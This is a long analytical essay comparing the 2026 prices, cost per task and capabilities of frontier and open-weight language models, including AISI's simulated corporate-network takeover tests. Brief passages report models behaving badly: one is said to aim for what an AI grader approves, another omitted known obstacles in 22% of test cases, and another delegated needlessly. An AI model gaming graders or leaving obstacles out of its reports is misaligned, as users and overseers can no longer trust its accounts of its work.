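The case for an industry-wide jump is stronger in cybersecurity. AISI's simulation "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

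The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. Mythos Preview failed AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching that equipment.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved further along in the model's development. It finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI notes that large changes in capability can occur without a new model release. A later checkpoint of a model normally has the same number of parameters, so extra parameters don't explain the newer checkpoint's results.

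Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index. The version of Mythos that participants received in April was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. Epoch is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic's credits also paid for much extra searching. In curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising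 a flaw may be easier than finding it unaided in a large program. Still, the model's high price was at best weak evidence that it was unusually good at finding flaws.

### GPT-5.5 at a fifth of the input price

By the end of April OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 at $5/$30. The model finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI later gave the result as 3 of 10, which equalled Mythos Preview's first result. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, wrote on 30 April that the two models were comparable but that anyone could already use GPT-5.5.

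Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both above AISI's previous trend on shorter cyber tasks, in which the length of task a model could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

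The newer Mythos checkpoint was probably better than GPT-5.5, but ten attempts each are too few to establish this. If the two models were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, Mythos Preview would get at least six of the nine by chance about 18% of the time. GPT-5.5's failure to finish "Cooling Tower" also suggests that Mythos was better, as does Epoch's index, which puts GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the cyber trend and Mythos Preview seven. Epoch says many people had judged the two equal because they looked at the early Mythos checkpoint, or at benchmarks on which both models scored close to full marks.

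The cheaper model could still cost less per completed attack. Suppose each attempt at the simulation used the full allowance of 100 million tokens, all charged at the input price. An attempt would cost $2,500 with Mythos Preview and $500 with GPT-5.5. At success rates of 6 in 10 and 3 in 10, respectively, a completed attack would cost about $4,200 with Mythos Preview and $1,700 with GPT-5.5. The real bills would differ, because output costs more and providers often charge less for text a model has already read. But Mythos Preview would need to succeed about five times as often as GPT-5.5 to make up for its price, which is impossible on this test because GPT-5.5 already succeeds 30% of the time.

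Buyers couldn't use price to compare Anthropic's models with OpenAI's. Within Anthropic's range, the high price correctly indicated a more capable tier, which two further Opus releases failed to overtake. But within a month, anyone with an OpenAI account could buy much of the same cyber ability in GPT-5.5 for a fifth of the input price. The lower price doesn't show that a small model was enough, since OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5.5's size and may have accepted a thinner margin.

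## The price cuts of June to November 2026

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview came from different companies, so the gap between their prices could reflect differences between the models or just the companies' pricing habits. The second half of 2026 offers better evidence, because some prices changed while the model stayed the same, and some new models cost less than the older ones they outperformed.

OpenAI's models, from cheapest to most expensive, were Luna, Terra, Sol and, from September, Astra. Anthropic's main models were Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Mythos was Fable with fewer safeguards, for vetted users. The prices up to September come from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). Most of the November prices come from TecAdmin (2026), a software site that compiled them from the companies' own pages. Cached input is text that the developer has already processed in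 the same conversation.

| Date | Model | Input/output | Cached input | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5/$30 | $0.50 | New model at GPT-5.5's price |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1/$6 | $0.10 | New model |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2/$10 | $0.20 | New model at a temporary price |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5/$25 | $0.50 | New model at Opus 4.8's price |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20/$1.20 | $0.02 | Price only |
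| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2/$10 | $0.20 | Temporary price made permanent |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4/$20 | $0.40 | Price only, for three months |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10/$50 | $0.25 | New model; Fable 5's cached input cost $1 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | $1.00 | New model |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2/$10 | $0.20 | New model |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 | $0.20 | New model |
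| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2/$10 | $0.10 | New model |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8/$40 | $0.20 | New model |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | $2/$10 | – | General release, price to double on 1 December |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8/$40 | $0.40 | New model |

### When the price moved and the model did not

OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% 34 days after announcing the model. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) puts the cut three weeks after launch and notes that price cuts often come months after a launch. Luna's price per token fell from a fifth of Sol's on 29 July to a twenty-fifth on 30 July. Anyone estimating Luna's size from its price would have had to divide their estimate by five.

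OpenAI attributed the price cuts to greater efficiency. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol rewrote some of the low-level software that runs the model, which helped cut the cost of serving it by 20%, and that Sol's experiments raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's engineers, who explain that Sol looked for calculations that could be done in advance, skipped or run in parallel, so that the chips spent less time idle.

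Even if the two gains are entirely separate, they lower the cost of a token by about 30% (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70), far short of 80%. OpenAI also cut Terra's price by 20% that day and left Sol's unchanged. Better software for running the whole GPT-5.6 family might explain Terra's cut, but it can't explain why the changes in the three prices differed so much.

If OpenAI still covered its costs at the new price, and those costs had just fallen by 30%, the old price was at least 3.5 times the earlier cost of serving Luna. If the margin was smaller than that, OpenAI either had large savings that it didn't quantify or was selling Luna at a loss at the new price.

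Google, by contrast, announced a price increase. According to TecAdmin, Gemini 4 Carbon and the more economical Gemini 4 Argon had an introductory price of $2/$10 until 30 November, after which both would cost $4/$20. Google had no reason to expect its serving costs to double on 1 December, so at most one of the two prices could have reflected cost plus its usual margin.

A temporary price also makes cost comparisons unreliable. Google says that its faster Gemini 4 Neon, at $3/$15, costs 32% less per task than Carbon. This implies that Neon uses about 9% fewer tokens per task than Carbon if Google compared it with Carbon's full price, but less than half as many if it used the introductory price.

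Anthropic had planned to raise Sonnet 5's price to $3/$15 after the launch period but kept it at $2/$10. *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), the company's official rate card from the end of August, lists the lower price and excludes promotional offers.

### Better models at lower prices

Anthropic gave the clearest official explanation for a lower price when it launched Opus 5.5. In the launch announcement, quoted by Woolf, Anthropic wrote that "Opus 5.5 requires less compute to serve than Opus 5" and that the price reflects this. This doesn't establish that Opus 5.5 is a smaller model, because fewer active parameters, a more compact key-value cache or better software could each have reduced the compute.

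Input and output prices fell by 20%, and the price of cached input fell by 60%. Anthropic estimates that the model costs 40% less to run. If customers use the same number of tokens as before, a 40% saving means cached input made up half of their bill before the cut.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on the same day as Opus 5.5, at half the discounted price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Woolf calls it a dud. A week later OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol, which he found comparable to GPT-6 Astra, a model that cost five times as much. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same input and output prices as GPT-6 Sol, so anyone judging by those prices would have missed the improvement. Woolf based his verdicts largely on his own use, and the figures for the next version are less favorable to Sol. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding benchmark, but on the broader Artificial Analysis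 Intelligence Index it scored 57 to Astra's 62.

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November, is a rare closed model with a known size. TecAdmin lists it at 2.4 trillion total parameters, of which 71 billion are active, and gives its price per million tokens as $1.50 for input and $4.50 for output. It has more total parameters than the original GPT-4 reportedly had, yet its output costs less than a thirteenth of GPT-4's $60, probably partly because so few of its parameters are active.

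### Efficiency, competition and margin

Efficiency is the explanation for the price cuts with the most direct evidence, though all of it comes from the companies selling the models. OpenAI gave percentages for its savings, and Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less compute. Neither account explains the whole pattern of cuts.

The evidence for competition is circumstantial but hard to dismiss. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10/$50, the same price as Fable 5.1, released two days earlier. In November Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at $8/$40, and eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Wonder has the same standard rates as Opus 5.5, $4/$20, which is also what Google planned to charge for Carbon. Four companies with different models are very unlikely to have identical costs,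 so some of them must have been looking at one another's prices. The hosts of open-weight models in the study by Li and colleagues seem to have done the same.

Woolf argues that customers can now switch models by changing a setting in their coding software, which leaves AI developers little protection from cheaper rivals. This probably mattered most for Luna. OpenAI published a chart of quality against cost per task with the price cut, and Woolf reads it as showing that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro would have beaten Luna at Luna's old price. DeepSeek had been selling its small V4 Flash at $0.14/$0.28 since April. Axios also mentions pressure from Chinese open-weight models, and The Decoder interprets the cut the same way in *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*. OpenAI made its deepest cut where the open-weight alternatives were strongest, while Sol's price didn't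 change for another three weeks.

No direct evidence on margins is available. The 3.5-fold markup calculated for Luna is right only if OpenAI's published savings are complete and the new price covers its costs. OpenAI also said it was building more capacity, so new chips may have reduced the need to limit demand. Efficiency gains probably made most of these cuts affordable, and competition probably determined which models got them and when.

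### Why cached input dominates an agent's token use

A language model has no memory of earlier requests, so an agent's harness resends the whole conversation at every step. The developer can keep the key-value cache from the previous step and skip the arithmetic for the repeated text. Cached input therefore costs much less than new input, but it isn't free because the developer still has to store and reread the cache.

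Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each adding 4,000 tokens to the conversation, and the model writes 1,000 tokens per step. The harness sends 5.1 million input tokens in total, of which 4.9 million, or 96%, are repeats. That is the bottom of the range of 96% to 99% that Woolf gives for coding agents. The bill for this job, leaving out the extra charge for storing new text in the cache, would be:

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Opus 5.5 |
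|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $4.90 | $1.23 | $0.98 | $1.96 | $0.98 |
| New input | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.60 | $1.60 | $0.80 |
| Output | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | $9.40 | $5.73 | $4.58 | $5.56 | $2.78 |

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's base price but made cached input 75% cheaper. That change alone cuts the bill in this example by 39%. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same headline price, but the example costs 21% more on Astra. Opus 5.5 charges half as much as Fable 5.2 for new input and output but the same for cached input, so its total bill is more than half of Fable 5.2's.

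Woolf estimates that the Fable 5.1 cut saves 70% to 75%, which is too high because it treats cached input's share of the tokens as its share of the bill. In tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task at maximum effort. It would have cost about $5.16 at the old price for cached input, so the cut saved 27%. The cut was $0.75 per million cached tokens, which implies that each task used nearly 1.9 million of them.

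The bill also depends on how often the developer's system finds the earlier text in its cache, which Woolf puts at 90% to 100% of the time. Artificial Analysis used 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens to test Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. The tokens would have cost $16,660 if every input token had come from the cache, and about $27,700 if 5% had been charged as new input. That difference of about $11,000 is much more than the 20% price cut saves.

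### When a cheaper token buys a more expensive task

The cost per task often changed differently from the price per token. The first four rows of the table below use the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at maximum effort. They come from different versions of the index, so only the two models within a row are comparable. The last row uses FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project.

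| Comparison | Price per token | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 against Fable 5.1 | 20% lower | about twice as high |
| Fable 5.1 against Fable 5 | the same, but cached input 75% lower | 20% higher |
| GPT-6.2 Astra against GPT-6 Astra | 20% lower, cached input 60% lower | 36% lower |
| Sonnet 5 against Opus 4.8 | 40% lower | 16% higher |
| Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) against Fable 5.2 (high effort) | half, but cached input the same | 91% higher |

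Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis gives a cost of $4.47 at low effort and says costs vary by up to 2.9 times across settings, so the most expensive setting cost about $13. If both figures use the same version of the index, Fable 5.2 used roughly two and a half times as many tokens. The extra tokens helped raise the best score from 50 to 65.

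Fable 5.1 had already cost more per task than Fable 5 because it wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* reports that Sonnet 5, at its planned price of $3/$15, likewise cost more per task than Opus 4.8, which has a higher list price ($2.29 against $1.97). Anthropic instead kept Sonnet 5 at $2/$10, which made it cheaper per task than Opus 4.8, at $1.53 against $1.80 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

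*Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports the same problem in a small private test of matching audio recordings to printed text. Opus 5 was cheaper per output token than GPT-5.6 Sol but cost 21% to 80% more per unit of work, because it wrote 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Buntz had developed the prompt on GPT-5.6, which may have put Opus at a disadvantage.

GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper than GPT-6 Astra on both measures. The Albanian news report *Testet e pavarura*, which relays TechTimes, says Artificial Analysis found that the cost per task fell from $6.24 to $4.00. The testing company Vals AI found that the cost fell by about half, from $21.28 to $10.68. The 20% cut in list price alone would have lowered Artificial Analysis' figure only to $4.99, so the rest of that drop must come from fewer tokens and cheaper cached input.

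OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims record scores on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's cost and 5% of Fable 5.2's. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that OpenAI ran Astra at its second-highest effort setting and Fable at its highest, and that Fable's score covered 113 tasks while Astra's covered 122. When both ran at maximum effort on Artificial Analysis' tasks, Astra cost 15% as much as Fable and scored 3 points lower.

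Maximum effort is often poor value. In Anthropic's tests on FrontierCode, reported by Franzen, Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at high effort, its default setting, and $44.70 at maximum, where it scored lower than at the setting just below. Opus 5.5 nearly matched Fable's high-effort score, but only at maximum effort, which cost $12.82 per task. Maximum effort does help on the Artificial Analysis index. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a newsletter review by thezvi, reports that Fable scores 65 at maximum and 62 one setting below, which ties it with Astra.

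Developers have also started to sell their models on cost per task. When GPT-6 Astra launched at two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman argued that buyers want "the price per task" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*). OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra needed fewer tokens than Sol for similar scores on the Intelligence Index, but that its higher price outweighed the saving.

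### How a buyer should choose

A buyer also pays for failed attempts and for checking the work, which often costs more than the model does. With checking added, and if every failure gets caught, the *Cost-of-Pass* formula gives the average cost of a usable result as:

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose an attempt costs $4.00 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $26.54 with Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, and Astra succeeds 60% of the time on the buyer's tasks. The checker is an engineer paid $120 an hour, the rate in Ord's comparison of agents with people. The last column gives the success rate Fable needs to match Astra's value for money.

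| Checking | Cost of a usable result from Astra | Success rate Fable needs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic and free | $6.67 | impossible (398%) |
| Half an hour ($60) | $107 | 81% |
| Two hours ($240) | $407 | 66% |

When software can check the work, Fable at maximum effort is a waste of money. The longer a person spends checking, the more the success rate matters relative to the difference between the two models' prices, because the $22.54 difference equals the cost of only 11 minutes of the engineer's time.

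The benchmark scores alone don't justify paying for Fable's maximum setting on most work. If Fable succeeded 65% of the time and the other model 62%, matching their index scores, Fable would be the better buy only when a check cost more than about $460, or nearly four hours of the engineer's time. An index score isn't a success rate, though, and on a buyer's own tasks the gap could be much wider, or the other model could succeed more often.

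Buyers could instead try Astra first and give Fable only the tasks that Astra fails. If checking is free and Astra succeeds on 60% of tasks, this costs $14.62 per task on average, compared with $26.54 for sending everything to Fable. If each check costs $60, it costs $98.62, compared with $86.54, because the 40% of tasks that Astra fails must be checked twice. Trying Astra first saves money only if a check takes less than about 15 minutes.

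Repeated attempts are rarely independent, since a model that misunderstands a task once will probably misunderstand it again. This makes retrying with a cheap model less attractive than the formula suggests, and switching models after a failure more attractive. A cheaper model can also consult Fable when it gets stuck, so the buyer pays for Fable only for the hard parts.

Models may also differ in how much checking their work needs. thezvi finds Astra very good at difficult problems and good at producing what an AI grader would approve of, but poor at working out what the user wanted. *Testet e pavarura* reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to mention known obstacles in 22% of cases, twice the rate of GPT-6 Astra. If Astra's work takes just 15 minutes longer to check than Fable's, the extra time cancels out its price advantage.

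For coding with good automated tests, GPT-6.2 Sol looks like the sensible first choice. If OpenAI's figures are accurate, it nearly matches Astra's FrontierCode score at about a fifth of the cost. Fable 5.2 at high effort suits work that a person has to review line by line. It is harder to say when to choose Opus 5.5. Anthropic recommends it for most coding and knowledge work, and its tokens are cheaper, but buyers who need its maximum setting should first try Fable at high effort.

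### What businesses did

Businesses sent a larger share of their requests to the most capable models over these months. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a study from December 2026, finds that weekly requests per active business user rose 3.5-fold for its large reasoning models and 1.4-fold overall between 20 April and 22 November, so the large models' share grew about 2.5-fold.

The study doesn't mention price, so it can't show whether businesses were responding to better models or cheaper ones. It compared 19 departments, such as engineering and marketing, to see whether use of frontier models grew fastest where GPT-5.6 had improved most on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. The correlation was 0.34, which means benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth. With only 19 departments, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

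The study also counts requests, and one agent can make dozens of them during a long task. Spending would be a better measure of demand. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which routes requests to many developers' models. Vercel's customers paid 57% less per token in autumn than in April, according to the data, but spent more overall.

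## Open-weight models, whose size and price are both public

The sizes of most models that got cheaper in 2026 are secret, so their prices can't show how closely price follows size. Open-weight models allow a direct test, because their developers publish parameter counts and competition between hosts limits profit margins.

### Dense models, where price follows size

*Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses prices from the winter of 2024–25, blended at three input tokens to one output token. On the low-priced host Deep Infra, a linear fit to model size explained 90% of the variation in dense models' prices. MIRI also took the lowest market price for each of nine dense models, on the theory that competition pushes the cheapest host's price towards its costs. Those prices started at about 3 cents per million tokens and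 rose by about 2 cents for every 10 billion parameters.

Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, found the same pattern in Alibaba's dense Qwen3 models. They assumed that price was proportional to size and used one host's price for the 32-billion-parameter model to predict prices for three smaller models. Their predictions came within 6% of the average price hosts charged.

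| Dense models | Parameters | Price per million tokens | Price per 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest host, winter 2024–25 | 8 billion | $0.03 | 3.8 cents |
| | 70 billion | $0.20 | 2.9 cents |
| | 405 billion | $0.90 | 2.2 cents |
| Qwen3, typical host | 4 billion | $0.05 | 12.5 cents |
| | 8 billion | $0.09 | 11.3 cents |
| | 14 billion | $0.17 | 12.1 cents |
| | 32 billion | $0.36 | 11.3 cents |

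Within each group, larger models cost more. An 8-billion-parameter model costs three times as much in one group as in the other, probably in large part because MIRI used the cheapest host's price and Alazraki and colleagues used an average. Hosts charged from $0.20 to $2.90 for Llama 3.1 70B. Amazon charged $2.86 for Llama 3 70B and $0.72 for Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size. Price is a good guide to the size of a dense model only if the analyst picks every price in the same way.

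For closed models, the line gives at most an upper limit on size. MIRI calculates that hosts could have served a dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price and one with 2 trillion at GPT-4o's. MIRI expected the true sizes to be smaller than these limits, which are seven and ten times Erdil's respective estimates.

### Mixture-of-experts models, which have two sizes

Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion total parameters, 49 billion of them active. Meta's Muse Glimmer is a dense model with 30 billion parameters. The Mistral model stores 35 times as many parameters but uses 1.6 times as many for each token. On MIRI's line, Muse Glimmer should cost about 9 cents per million tokens. Mistral Large 4 should cost about 13 cents if its price follows the active count and more than $2 if it follows the total.

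MIRI compared five older mixture-of-experts models with the trend of price against size for dense models. Three were priced between a dense model of their active size and one of their total size. The other two were priced above a dense model of their total size. These results are roughly in line with the cost of serving such models, but five models with few hosts are not enough to establish a formula.

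Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion total parameters and 71 billion active ones, and its price also implies a size between the two. The price comes to $2.25 at MIRI's mix of tokens, which matches a dense model with about a trillion parameters. The agreement may be partly luck, because the line relating price to size was nearly two years old by then and Alibaba sets its own margin.

Li and colleagues found that neither parameter count determines price, but they looked only at selected large models. Their evidence is a chart of list prices, without a fitted line or a correlation, so it rules out a simple rule but doesn't measure how strongly size and price are related. MIRI's dense models covered a fifty-fold range of sizes, which makes a trend much easier to see than it would be among large models alone.

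The two studies also differ on how much prices vary between hosts. MIRI often found a tenfold spread for the same model, while most hosts in the Chinese sample charged close to the developer's price. If hosts copy the developer, twenty matching prices provide little more information about serving costs than one. Li and colleagues also warn that a host may have compressed or otherwise altered a model while keeping its name, so customers may not be getting a model of the published size.

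### Open-weight prices in 2026

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang et al., 2026) lists the official prices of six models it classes as open and two closed ones. It tests all eight on 166 office and research tasks, first as a single agent and then with permission to hand parts of the work to sub-agents. The table shows the change in success rate with delegation, in percentage points, and the cost at these prices of the 50-step agent job used earlier to compare Fable, Astra and Opus.

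| Model | Input/output | Cached input | 50-step job | Change with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $2.98/$14.91 | $0.30 | $2.81 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $1.79/$5.37 | $0.22 | $1.70 | +10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40/$4.40 | $0.26 | $1.77 | +4.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July version) | $0.45/$1.34 | $0.02 | $0.26 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | $0.31/$1.25 | $0.06 | $0.42 | +3.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.15/$0.50 | $0.03 | $0.20 | +1.2 |
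| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | $4/$20 | $0.40 | $3.76 | −21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (closed) | $2/$10 | $0.20 | $1.88 | −4.2 |

Open weights don't guarantee a low price. The job costs $2.81 on Kimi K3, slightly more than the $2.78 it costs on the closed Claude Opus 5.5. Among the six open models, output prices differ 30-fold, but the cost of the job differs only 14-fold. The job costs less on Qwen3.8-Max than on GLM-5.3 because Qwen's cached input is cheap, even though its other prices are higher.

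DeepSeek's entry is its peak-hour price, which for output is nearly five times the April price. A price that depends on the time of day reflects how busy the chips are, so nobody could infer a single parameter count from it.

Among the open models, the more expensive ones gained more from delegation, with DeepSeek the main exception. The two closed models cost more than most of the open ones but did worse with delegation. GPT-5.6 Sol used sub-agents on 93.5% of the tasks that didn't need them. These changes measure only one skill, and a model that does well alone has less to gain from help. Ding and colleagues also built their test on Kimi Code, which is made by Kimi K3's developer and may have favoured that model.

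### How well size predicts performance

Comparing models from one family avoids many of the training differences that complicate other comparisons. Alazraki and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models on 753 search and programming tasks, sorted by how long each takes a skilled person. The figures show the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate as a share of the 32-billion-parameter model's.

| Time a person needs | Search | Programming |
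|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 seconds | 87% | 92% |
| 12.5 minutes to an hour | 25% | 17% |

The larger model, eight times the size of the smaller one, performed about as well as it on the easiest tasks but much better on the hardest. It didn't reliably use few enough tokens to offset its higher price. If both models use the same number of tokens, an attempt with the smaller one costs 14% as much, and the smaller model still costs less per hard programming task solved. But it would leave at least 83% of those tasks unsolved.

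Dai and Fan (2026) made a much broader comparison in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*. They asked 205 models to count identical items in a string, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

For the 103 models with public sizes, the rank correlation between total parameters and counting capacity was 0.69. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The price of output tokens on 25 August 2026 had a correlation of 0.60 with counting capacity. Dai and Fan point out that price and size are related, so the two figures aren't independent evidence.

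Total parameters predicted counting performance much better than active parameters did. Among the 53 models for which both figures were public, the correlations were 0.65 for total parameters and 0.16 for active ones. The correlations were similar among the 29 mixture-of-experts models alone, at 0.66 and 0.25. This makes it harder to infer capability from price, because the cost of a token on a large system depends mainly on the number of active parameters.

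A correlation of 0.65 also leaves a lot unexplained. When Dai and Fan predicted each model's capacity from its total size and the results of the other models, size accounted for about 35% of the variation.

Size probably matters less for most work than it does for counting. Across 77 models that can answer with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on increased token use by a median factor of 224 but left median counting capacity unchanged. Capacity also rose only 1.6-fold across release years. On mathematics and programming benchmarks, by contrast, reasoning and better training have let small models overtake much larger ones.

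Counting also doesn't track those other abilities closely. Its correlation with scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, is only 0.31. The counting capacity of Claude Opus models stayed at about 600 items over four releases, while METR's estimate of the length of tasks they could complete rose from 100 minutes to 719. In later releases the capacity fell below 180. The 0.69 correlation is good evidence that size matters for something, but expecting the same correlation with programming skill would be a mistake.

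### Why size says little among the top ten

Size can correlate strongly with scores across all models and still barely help to rank the best ones, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Going from 1 billion parameters to 1 trillion outweighs most differences in data and training. Among ten leading models, sizes and scores are much closer together, so those differences matter relatively more.

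Choosing the models by their scores further weakens the link between size and score. A large model can reach the top ten with ordinary training, but a small one needs exceptionally good training. The smaller models in the top ten therefore tend to be better trained, which offsets some of the advantage of size.

The correlation of 0.69 can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose log size and log capacity follow bell curves and their relationship is equally strong at every level. In the whole group, the larger of two randomly chosen models has the higher capacity about three times in four. In the top tenth by capacity, the correlation falls to between 0.35 and 0.4, and the larger model has the higher capacity only about six times in ten. With ten models, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would appear by chance almost a third of the time even if size and capacity were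 unrelated.

Measurement error adds to the problem. Two counting tests of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%. That hardly matters across the whole catalogue, where capacities span two orders of magnitude, but it can easily change the order of the top models.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary benchmarks. In the earlier comparison of six models from GPT-4 to Gemma 3, the smallest had the highest score. A twofold difference in size would be a poor basis for choosing between two leading models, and comparing their results on the intended work would be more useful.

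### The Densing Law and comparisons across dates

Gemma 3, the smallest of those six models, was also the newest. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, try to measure how quickly developers learn to get the same performance from fewer parameters. They define a model's capability density as

effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

where the effective count is the size that a reference model would need to match its score. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

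The effective parameter counts come from two fitted curves. The first links model size to loss on the test answers, using six small models of 5 million to 830 million parameters trained for this purpose. The second links that loss to benchmark scores, using larger open models as well. Working backwards through both curves, from score to loss to size, gives a model's effective size.

They applied this to 29 open-weight base models (models before fine-tuning) on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled every 3.3 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a figure of about 3.5 months for reasoning benchmarks, but finds no comparable gain in how many facts a model of a given size can recall.

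If the parameters needed for a fixed score halve every 3.5 months, they fall about 11-fold in a year and 116-fold in two. Matching a 1-trillion-parameter model would take about 93 billion parameters a year later. On benchmarks that follow the law, a 100-billion-parameter model could beat one ten times its size from a little over a year earlier. Someone who compared models of different dates by size, without correcting for this, would often pick the weaker one.

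GPT-4 and Gemma 3 allow a rough check of the law. Given GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters, the law predicts that a model two years later would need about 16 billion to match it. Gemma 3 came out two years later with 27 billion parameters and scored higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The prediction is surprisingly close, although the index uses different tests and GPT-4's size is unconfirmed.

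Prices for a fixed level of ability fell even faster. Xiao and colleagues report that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 267-fold from January 2023 to late 2024. If cost is proportional to size, their law accounts for about a 125-fold drop over 23 months. Cheaper chips, better serving software and thinner margins could explain the remaining factor of about two.

Higher density doesn't mean that a model took less compute to train. The reference model gets 1 trillion training tokens whatever its size, so the extra text raises the density of a small model trained on 15 trillion, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Much of the apparent gain may come from this overtraining. Distillation seems to explain less of it than one might expect, since Xiao and colleagues found that the distilled and pruned models they checked usually had lower density than the originals.

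There are reasons to be cautious about the exact doubling time. The reference curve is based on models with fewer than a billion parameters, so applying it to large models requires a lot of extrapolation. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate also depends on the benchmarks and reference models chosen. Several of them work for ModelBest, and according to Tsinghua University the team has released its own series of models that are capable for their size, called MiniCPM. Their main example is a 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM model that matched Mistral 7B four months after Mistral 7B was released.

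The law also describes only the densest models at each date, and many others are far less dense. It predicts that the number of parameters needed for a given score would fall by about 13% in the three weeks between the releases of Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B, but Mistral matched Falcon's score with 96% fewer. An outsider who judged those two models by size would have been misled even after correcting for release date.

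## Estimating hidden model sizes from what models know

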